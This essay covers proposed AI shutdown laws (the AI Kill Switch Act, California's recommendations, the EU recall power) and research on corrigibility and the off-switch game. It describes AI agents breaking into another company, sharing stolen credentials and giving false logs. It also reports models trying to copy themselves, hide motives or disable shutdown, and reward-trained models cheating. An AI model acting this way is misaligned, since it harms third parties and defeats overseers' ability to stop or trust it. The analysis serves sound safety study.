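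The exceptions Anthropic sought were a different kind of control. They were contract terms, which the Pentagon could read and reject before it relied on the model, and such terms do not in themselves give a supplier the technical means to stop an operation. But the government still needed Anthropic after refusing them. Four months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, some of those agencies were on the list of organisations cleared to use Mythos 5.

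## The AI Kill Switch Act and other plans for government shutdown orders

The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export rule because it had no law that let it shut down an AI system directly. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to give the government that power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown.

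The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the June order and the July breach of Hugging Face. Lieu's published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the breach cannot have been the original reason for the bill. The official record lists the introduced version as H.R. 9917. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that version's thresholds, deadlines, penalties and exclusion for testing, which match the draft.

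In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

A system counts as "covered technology" if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a company that owns its chips cannot avoid coverage by reporting a lower cost. If one chip rents for $2 an hour, the threshold is 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for about three and a half months.

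The bill covers companies that operate such a system or build one into their own product, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had no revenue in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, a new model stays outside the bill at least until the following January, even though people know least about a model's faults in its first months. If the condition applies to all of a company's large models together, the exemption disappears for established companies but remains for newcomers. DHS could settle which reading applies when it updates both definitions,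 which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

### What companies would have to be able to do

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the detailed rules would come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. Within 90 days, it would have to require four capabilities:

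- stopping inference, which means running a trained model to produce output
- ending users' access
- suspending an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers a risk
- shutting the system down

The sponsors say the bill would also establish a graduated response, from slowing a system down to stopping it, but under the draft CISA only has to consider requiring one. The measures could include cutting a model's computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

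The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown or complete one within a set time, and DHS does not have to verify compliance until it has issued an order. In July, OpenAI took about ten days to find and stop every version of its test agents, even though it controlled its own servers. A company that slow could truthfully state that it had all four capabilities. CISA could add drills and time limits to its rules, but the bill would be better if it required them.

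### When DHS could order a shutdown

Before it issues an order, DHS has to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds, all of them outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
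- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is very broad, and its examples include disobeying the operator in a high-stakes setting and changing safety restrictions without permission. If an agent built on a covered model deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, that might count. DHS could hardly withdraw a whole model over one database, because the order has to be proportionate to the incident, but it would have legal grounds to intervene.

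The bill allows an order only after an incident has happened, so an alarming test result would not be enough. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft mentions credible risk only in connection with the graduated measures that CISA might make companies build.

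A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the request fails if DHS doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when members of Congress had to ask who could decide to restore access.

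A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that barely meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty would be ruinous. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could profit from disobeying, at least until a court intervened. DHS can ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be a more serious threat to the biggest companies than the penalties.

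### Whether the bill would have applied in June and July

The sponsors say the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The draft gives reason to doubt this in both cases.

In June, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. DHS would probably have had no covered incident on which to base an order, because the discovery came from testing, there were no known deaths or large losses, and the model was doing what the researchers asked rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The bill leaves the export rules unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter like Lutnick's after it became law.

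It is less clear whether the Act would cover the July breach. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability and used a model that the company had not released. Broadband Breakfast points to both facts as obstacles to coverage. On the narrow reading, the whole episode was structured testing, and OpenAI was not offering the model to third parties, since nobody outside the company could use it.

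The broad reading starts from the definition of red-teaming, which must take place in "a controlled environment". An agent inside Hugging Face's servers has left any environment that OpenAI controlled. The model was unreleased, but the third-party condition is part of the definition of a covered company, and OpenAI sells access to other models. Once a company qualifies, the shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include models it uses only internally.

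The broad reading is more convincing about the intrusion, because breaking into another company was not part of the test. However, the draft does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that a test continues until someone ends it. The narrow reading is more convincing about the unreleased model, because the third-party and revenue conditions both seem to refer to the same system. Congress could settle both questions by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects computers outside the test and that the shutdown duty includes internal models.

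Even on the broad reading, an order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion six days before OpenAI began stopping its tests. In this case, the reporting deadline mattered more than the power to give orders. The bill gives DHS no monitoring of its own, so DHS would usually learn of an incident from the company, which has 15 days to report. If OpenAI had treated the message board that its staff examined on 27 June as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. With a 48-hour limit, it would have been due on 29 June.

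### California's second attempt

Two years earlier, in 2024, California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047. As Jackson recounts in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, it would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down fully. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face opposed the bill, and critics called some of its requirements technically infeasible. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them. H.R. 9917 also selects models by cost. The expert report on AI policy that followed the veto did not mention a kill switch.

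On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). He appointed four outside experts to advise on the order. The proposals they considered included placing independent reviewers inside AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026).

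California published its recommendations on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

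Two of the recommendations would fill gaps in the federal bill. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency, and the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would also license outside auditors and might assign them to companies, to stop companies choosing their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

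These are only recommendations so far. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Because several of the largest AI companies are headquartered in California, a state order could cut off users around the world, most of whom can't vote there.

Congress may limit what the state can do. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI oversight, would as introduced bar states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. That could block the 48-hour deadline. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of the bill's two sponsors published an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand, but the revised bill had not yet appeared. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

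### Who decides, and on what evidence

Other proposals differ mainly in who would have to be convinced before a model goes offline. The table shows their status at the start of December 2026.

| Plan | Status | Who decides | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | In committee | DHS, with court review afterwards | A covered incident has occurred |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | The federal government | A serious and immediate danger |
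| California's recommendations | No bill yet | The state | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| EU recall power under the AI Act | Available since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission | A breach of the Act's duties or a serious systemic risk |

Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported at the time that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring the government to convince a court first would have protected Anthropic well in June, when officials gave it no details of the threat, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency. Agents at Hugging Face shared stolen credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted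 data, and few courts could act on a petition that quickly.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and that the summaries of these plans do not state what evidence would meet either standard. H.R. 9917 is more exact about deaths and dollar amounts, but its loss-of-control clause leaves nearly as much to judgement. Industry practice offers little help in defining a trigger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that companies' safety frameworks disagree about when to escalate, and that there is no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

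At least two more bills before Congress would require kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues list S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean among recent proposals.

The European Union already has a similar power. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The power comes from Article 93 of the AI Act, which also lets the AI Office open a formal dialogue with the company first and accept binding commitments instead. This procedure is better suited to a persistent fault in a model than to an attack in progress, such as an agent breaking into a bank.

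The Commission's power is also limited geographically. It could end European sales of an American model, but servers in Virginia would keep running and could still host an agent attacking a hospital in Hamburg. The July breach showed that, as with the American bill, it is unclear whether the power covers unreleased models, because OpenAI says the model behind the intrusion was internal and never on the market. The AI Office publishes nothing about the power's use, so outsiders don't know whether the Commission has used it.

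### What an order to a developer cannot reach

All these plans depend on a company being able to switch the model off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy on their own machines, and no later order can retrieve those copies. Hugging Face's investigators relied on such a copy in July, but an attacker can do the same.

A government could still order websites to stop offering the weights and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. That would inconvenience ordinary users and slow the model's spread, but it would have little effect on a criminal group with a copy and the chips to run it. The final text of SB 1047 reflected this limit by applying its shutdown duty only to copies that the developer controlled. H.R. 9917 covers companies that provide a model through a hosted service, a programming interface or a "similar mechanism", which may not include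 offering a file for download. When it updated the definitions, CISA would have to consider how companies make weights available.

The limit also affects models that never become public. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its private weights to a mid-sized firm. The firm adapts them for commercial hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

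H.R. 9917 would do little in this scenario. The firm probably earns far less than $500 million from the system, so DHS could not send it an order. The developer might qualify, but it could stop only the copies it runs itself. The government would have to go to court or rely on someone else, such as the data centre's owner.

A sufficiently capable agent might also make unauthorised copies of itself. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable a switch. One of the bill's supporters says some of these attempts occurred in controlled testing, which is weaker evidence than a successful escape. The attempts are still a reason to stop an agent early, while its developer knows where every copy is.

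### Chips, power and networks

Hardware controls could reach copies of an AI model that its developer cannot. In 2024, for example, the Center for a New American Security proposed a renewable licence key for data-centre chips. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a stricter version to Hall, in which each chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

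The interval between renewals determines how useful the control is and how much damage it can do. A monthly licence might let a rogue agent run for weeks after the authorities decided to stop it. If the chips needed a signal every minute, the authorities could stop the agent almost at once, but a short fault in the signalling service would also stop the chips in every hospital, bank and laboratory that used them. Whoever controlled the keys, legitimately or by theft, could shut down much of a country's AI. Chips already in use lack the mechanism, so it would take years to cover most of the world's computing power. Foreign buyers might also prefer chips that Washington could not turn off.

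Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a rogue AI system today. Officials would first have to find the system, which could be at any of many small sites because running a model takes far less computing than training one. Backup power also kept data centres running on two recent occasions when they lost their connection to the grid. Going to court is the most realistic way to compel an unwilling operator, but it takes time. Forced network disconnection has similar problems, because the legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the purpose, and everyone else on the same connection loses service.

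Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies only partly to H.R. 9917, which requires companies to build the means of stopping their own services but provides nothing for a system outside their control.

In a RAND study, Michael Vermeer examined three desperate measures against a rogue AI system that has spread around the world. Governments could release "hunter/killer" AI agents to find and disrupt it, shut down large parts of the internet, or detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The hunter/killer agents would be autonomous too, and someone would have to control them. The other two measures would cut off or destroy the systems on which hospitals, payments and food deliveries depend, so only a worse danger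 could justify them. For anything smaller, governments need to act while the system is still in a few known places.

### Arguments for and against a government power

The best argument for such a power is that a company starts losing revenue as soon as its models go offline and may lose customers to a competitor, while much of the harm from keeping them running falls on other people. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after staff discovered that an intruder had taken over an internal server. That decision endangered Hugging Face, which had no say in it.

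OpenAI suspended much of its own work after July, but its commercial interests had not ensured that it had a reliable way to find and halt its agents before they broke into another business. This weakens any argument from the bill's opponents that a company's reputation already gives it reason enough to stop. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, makes a related commercial argument. He says "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers with good controls will sell more.

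A second argument is that the government already intervenes, and does so badly. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, argued that the June order showed everyone involved needed a more stable regulatory system. Under a statute, companies would at least know the grounds for an order and where to appeal. H.R. 9917 would provide this only for the incidents it covers, and the government could still improvise in other cases.

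The main objection is that the government could abuse shutdown orders. Many people suspected in June that the administration was punishing a company it disliked, and H.R. 9917 would give one cabinet member the power to shut down a company's main product for at least several days. DHS would have to report to Congress on each order, but the draft sets no deadline for that report and exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws. Outsiders might again be unable to tell whether an order was motivated by security or politics. The appeals court could examine the evidence, but the draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

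Officials acting in good faith could also make mistakes. Nitzberg points out that they may have to decide before they have all the information, and a mistaken order against a widely used model would interrupt thousands of businesses at once. The bill addresses this with proportionate orders and a possible duty to move dependent operations to a backup, but these measures help only if companies have prepared. Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system".

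The objections are good reasons to restrict the power rather than reject it. Congress could let DHS act at once in an emergency but make each order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extends it. If the government could not produce its evidence, a company ordered to shut down for political reasons would be back online within three days, compared with the 18 days Anthropic waited in June.

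## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to accept being turned off

Shutdown laws work best if the AI system does not interfere. H.R. 9917 covers the case where it does, listing sabotage of a shutdown instruction among the incidents that could justify an order. Researchers have studied for more than a decade why a machine might resist shutdown and how to design one that has no reason to. Their best-known model is the off-switch game, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2016. In it, a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is unsure what people want and can expect them to decide well.

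### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

A machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for fetching coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 20 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so its average score is 8. If the robot loses one point for blocking the switch but is then certain to deliver the coffee, it scores 9. A robot that always picks the option with the highest average score will block the switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". When researchers write that such a machine "prefers" or "wants" an option, they mean only that the option scores higher in this calculation.

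Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This becomes difficult only when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a second system without a button.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the argument depends on what else the machine values. If the coffee robot lost five points for defying a person, blocking the switch would be worth only 4, less than the expected 8 from leaving it alone. But Soares and colleagues had already considered such penalties and found them unsatisfactory, because a machine that gains from resisting still has a reason to look for a way to resist that the penalty does not cover. They wanted a design that removes the gain itself, and the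 off-switch game is one attempt at this.

### Three choices and one unknown

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering an action. The action has some value to a human, called U, which can be positive or negative. The human knows U. The robot has only probabilities for it, but its goal is to achieve as much value for the human as possible. It has three choices:

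- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a value of U, or switches it off, for a value of 0.

The robot does not know U, so it has to compare averages. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] on average.

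The main result is that deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or switching off. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Taking averages preserves that order, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is strictly better than either alternative if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

The robot gains from the switch because the human's decision carries information about U. If lightning operated the switch, being turned off would provide no information about the action, and waiting could never be better than the better of the other two choices.

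### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a batch of old files. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the files are junk, in which case deleting them has a value of 10, and a 0.4 probability that somebody still needs them, in which case deleting them has a value of -10.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to someone who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's veto adds 4, which is the average loss it prevents.

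Real people make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether or not the files are junk. A good deletion then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and contributes 6 × (1 − e). A bad one goes ahead with probability e and contributes −4 × e. The total is 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4. If e is above 0.4, the agent scores higher by not asking.

| How the person decides | Value of deferring | Compared with acting |
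|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 | 4 more |
| Wrongly 10 percent of the time | 5 | 3 more |
| Wrongly 40 percent of the time | 2 | The same |
| By tossing a coin | 1 | 1 less |
| Approves everything | 2 | The same |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 2 less |

Deferring to someone who approves everything is worth 2, the same as if there were no switch. If that person stops one bad deletion in ten and approves everything else, the value rises only to 2.4. Real reviewers can come close to this, since usage records show that people approve nearly everything an agent proposes.

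The agent's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the agent puts the probability of junk at 0.99 instead of 0.6, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it gains from deferring only if the person errs less than one percent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even error rate is always the agent's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad, so a more confident agent needs a more reliable supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, a robot that is certain of U has a reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human.

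An agent has more reason to ask before acting when a mistake would do more harm. If deleting needed files counts as a loss of 100 rather than 10, an agent that is 99 percent sure still gains from deferring to anyone who errs less than about nine percent of the time. An agent that can do something irreversible should therefore ask even when it is nearly certain.

Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a car that wrongly classed a competent adult as unreliable to ignore the adult too.

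### The price of asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot performs best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers could make a robot so unsure of itself that it always defers, but an under-confident robot "will be ineffective". The loss in performance grows with the number of actions available, so it would be larger for a general assistant than for a robot with one decision to make.

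The model also leaves out the time and attention a person spends answering the agent's questions. In the file example, the agent gains 4 by deferring to a perfect supervisor, so acting alone is better if the time and attention each question takes are worth more than 4. An agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour can't sensibly ask about each one. It could ask about deletions and payments and carry out reversible steps on its own, much as some browser agents already do.

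Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

So far the robot has been uncertain but correctly built. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which value the gamble has. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

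The faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the human recommends, because it rates the gamble above the safe action either way. This leads to disaster in 5 percent of games and an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the human could gain in the best case. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot assigns no value to obeying it. The equivalent in the file example would be an agent that rated every deletion as useful and treated a refusal as the person's mistake.

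Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown instruction regardless of its calculations. The human could now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeyed, which gave an average of 0.9. But when Carey gave the faulty robot a path that avoided the point where the human could stop it, the robot took that path.

This is a serious weakness, because people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. The off-switch game guarantees cooperation only if the robot's uncertainty covers that mistake. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine should also have no incentive to remove the module.

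### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

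| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person approves. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

The assistant and the person do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer that any question concerns modern code, and approves the code only on version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75. Even though both want the same outcome and the person makes no mistakes, the best plan is for the assistant to act without asking half the time.

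Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which simple remedies backfire. In these cases, making the person better informed or slightly widening the channel for messages leads the assistant to defer less often under the best plan. But if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. In the file example, the person would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

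This gives agent designers a reason to make approval requests informative. A reviewer who sees the exact command, the files it affects and what the agent learned about them has a chance to decide well, while one who sees only "Proceed?" lacks the relevant information the agent has. But an agent can't realistically share everything it knows when it has read ten thousand documents and the reviewer has a minute.

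### Corrigibility and utility indifference

A year before the off-switch game, Soares and colleagues had approached the problem through the machine's goals. They introduced the idea of corrigibility and set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause others to press it.
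4. Any further agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements conflict. Suppose the machine expects 10 points from continuing its work. If it gets only 4 for shutting down, it loses 6 whenever somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to hide its mistakes. If it gets 15, it gains 5 and may misbehave on purpose to get somebody to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that setting the shutdown reward too low or too high creates these incentives.

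The obvious solution is to pay exactly 10, so that the machine gains nothing either way. Armstrong (2010) proposed this approach in *Utility indifference*, using the example of a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Utility indifference removes the reason an ordinary goal-seeking AI would have to take control of the detonator or the guard.

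But a machine that is indifferent to being turned off also has no reason to keep its off button working. Carey shows that it will avoid or dismantle the button for even a trivial benefit, such as reusing the parts, because it will choose an outcome worth 10.1 points over one worth 10. Under the full definition of corrigibility, a machine should tend to repair a broken button or at least report it. Soares and colleagues acknowledged that no proposal they examined met all five requirements.

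Unlike an indifferent machine, the robot in the off-switch game gains from keeping the switch in working order. However, this incentive depends on its estimate of the human's judgement, whereas an indifferent machine has no reason to resist a supervisor even if it rates that supervisor's judgement as poor.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson, proposes making shutdown the machine's goal, an option that Soares and colleagues had rejected. If such a system escaped human control and reached its off switch, it would turn itself off. But a system that cannot reach the switch might threaten or harm people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, but the risk makes the approach a poor choice for a system that can do a lot of damage while its switch stays out of reach.

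### Learning from interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error may come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. These interruptions, meant only to keep the robot dry, lower its average reward for working outside to 0.5, so it learns to stay indoors and neglect the more important job.

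Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite such interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. One common method, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that came next, even if it was forced, so interruptions distort what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa corrects this. Their proofs require the agent to keep exploring its surroundings, so people cannot interrupt it every time from the beginning.

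Newspapers called this work Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) objects to this description, arguing that installing a kill switch is not technically challenging and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. The paper is right that these are separate problems, but OpenAI's slow shutdown of its test agents showed that it is too optimistic about installing the switch.

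### Thornley's shutdown problem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that can influence the press will try to prevent it if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause it if it prefers to shut down. An agent can avoid both behaviours only if it has no preference between running and shutting down.

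Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the shutdown request. A dog that would like to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing could be harmful, so an agent that cares about the outcome should revise its estimate, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Thorstad's argument works for agents that give weight to what people want, but designers may fail to build one, as Carey's faulty robot illustrates.

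Thornley's remedy is to train an agent to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would rank a good two-hour run above a bad one, but it would not rank any two-hour run against any five-hour run, so it would have no reason to spend effort extending a two-hour run to five. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward for this, called DReST, which is lower when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The trained agent chooses at random between lengths but works competently within whichever one it gets.

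Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game in which an agent can collect two coins on a grid. The game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent steps on the button and collects both coins. A DReST agent does so only about half the time, and it would not press the button more often if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this a high "safety tax". The tax would be lower if people or ordinary software set the agent's running time, since the agent would rarely have to choose between a shorter and a longer run.

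### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a broad class of situations, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. To meet them all, Nayebi proposes five separate objectives, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

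The weights ensure that success at the task can never make up for violating the other objectives. If the task is worth at most 10 points and acting without approval loses 1,000, an agent that skips approval ends up far worse off even with a perfect result. The guarantee weakens gradually if the agent has learned the objectives imperfectly, so most of the difficulty lies in accurately measuring things like truthfulness and side effects.

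Nayebi also proves two limits. First, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that a hacker has modified, will ever violate these rules, although checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible. Second, an agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm on balance, because corrigibility guarantees only that it responds to people. To show that the design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant supervisor who stops the agent whenever its action would do more harm than good. The person in the worked example who approves everything does not meet that condition.

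*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences. It combines the uncertainty of the off-switch game with gaps in the machine's preferences, which are also central to Thornley's proposal.

### How far this applies to language models

ChatGPT and Claude differ from the robot in the off-switch game because they have no explicit estimate of U and no rule for choosing the highest average score. Training gives them tendencies that can vary with the wording of a request. The theorems therefore do not show that a language model will resist shutdown or guarantee that an uncertain one will defer. For example, a model can write that it is unsure whether to delete a file and still delete it.

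Predictions about what training produces are just as uncertain. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, argues formally that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in situations unlike their training. Thorstad explains that the argument treats goals that fit the training equally well as equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible for current models, which apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Some models have nevertheless interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence too narrow to show that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

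The theory does apply to the rewards that developers choose. In reinforcement learning, a model that earns points only for finishing tasks may learn to get around obstacles, including a person's objections. OpenAI's test agents in July may be an example.

The worked example can also help anyone decide when an agent must ask for approval, even if the agent never does the calculation. A company can estimate how often the agent is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, how many mistakes its reviewers catch and how much of their time each question takes. If the reviewers catch almost nothing, more approval prompts will not help, and the company should improve the review or take away the agent's permission to act.

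### Training models to stop

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by rewarding responses judged good by human raters or by another model applying written principles. They can use the same method to teach it to accept being stopped. Since the July incident, OpenAI has rewarded models for stopping safely.

The size of that reward raises the same difficulty that Soares and colleagues found with the shutdown button. Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a task, 0 for failing and 0.3 for stopping safely. The highest-scoring policy is to continue whenever the chance of success is above 30 percent. If stopping earned 0.9, the model would score highest by giving up even on tasks it could solve four times out of five. And if the scoring software counts cheating as a solution, cheating earns the full point, which is more than stopping earns. Developers therefore have to detect cheating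 before a reward for stopping can do much good.

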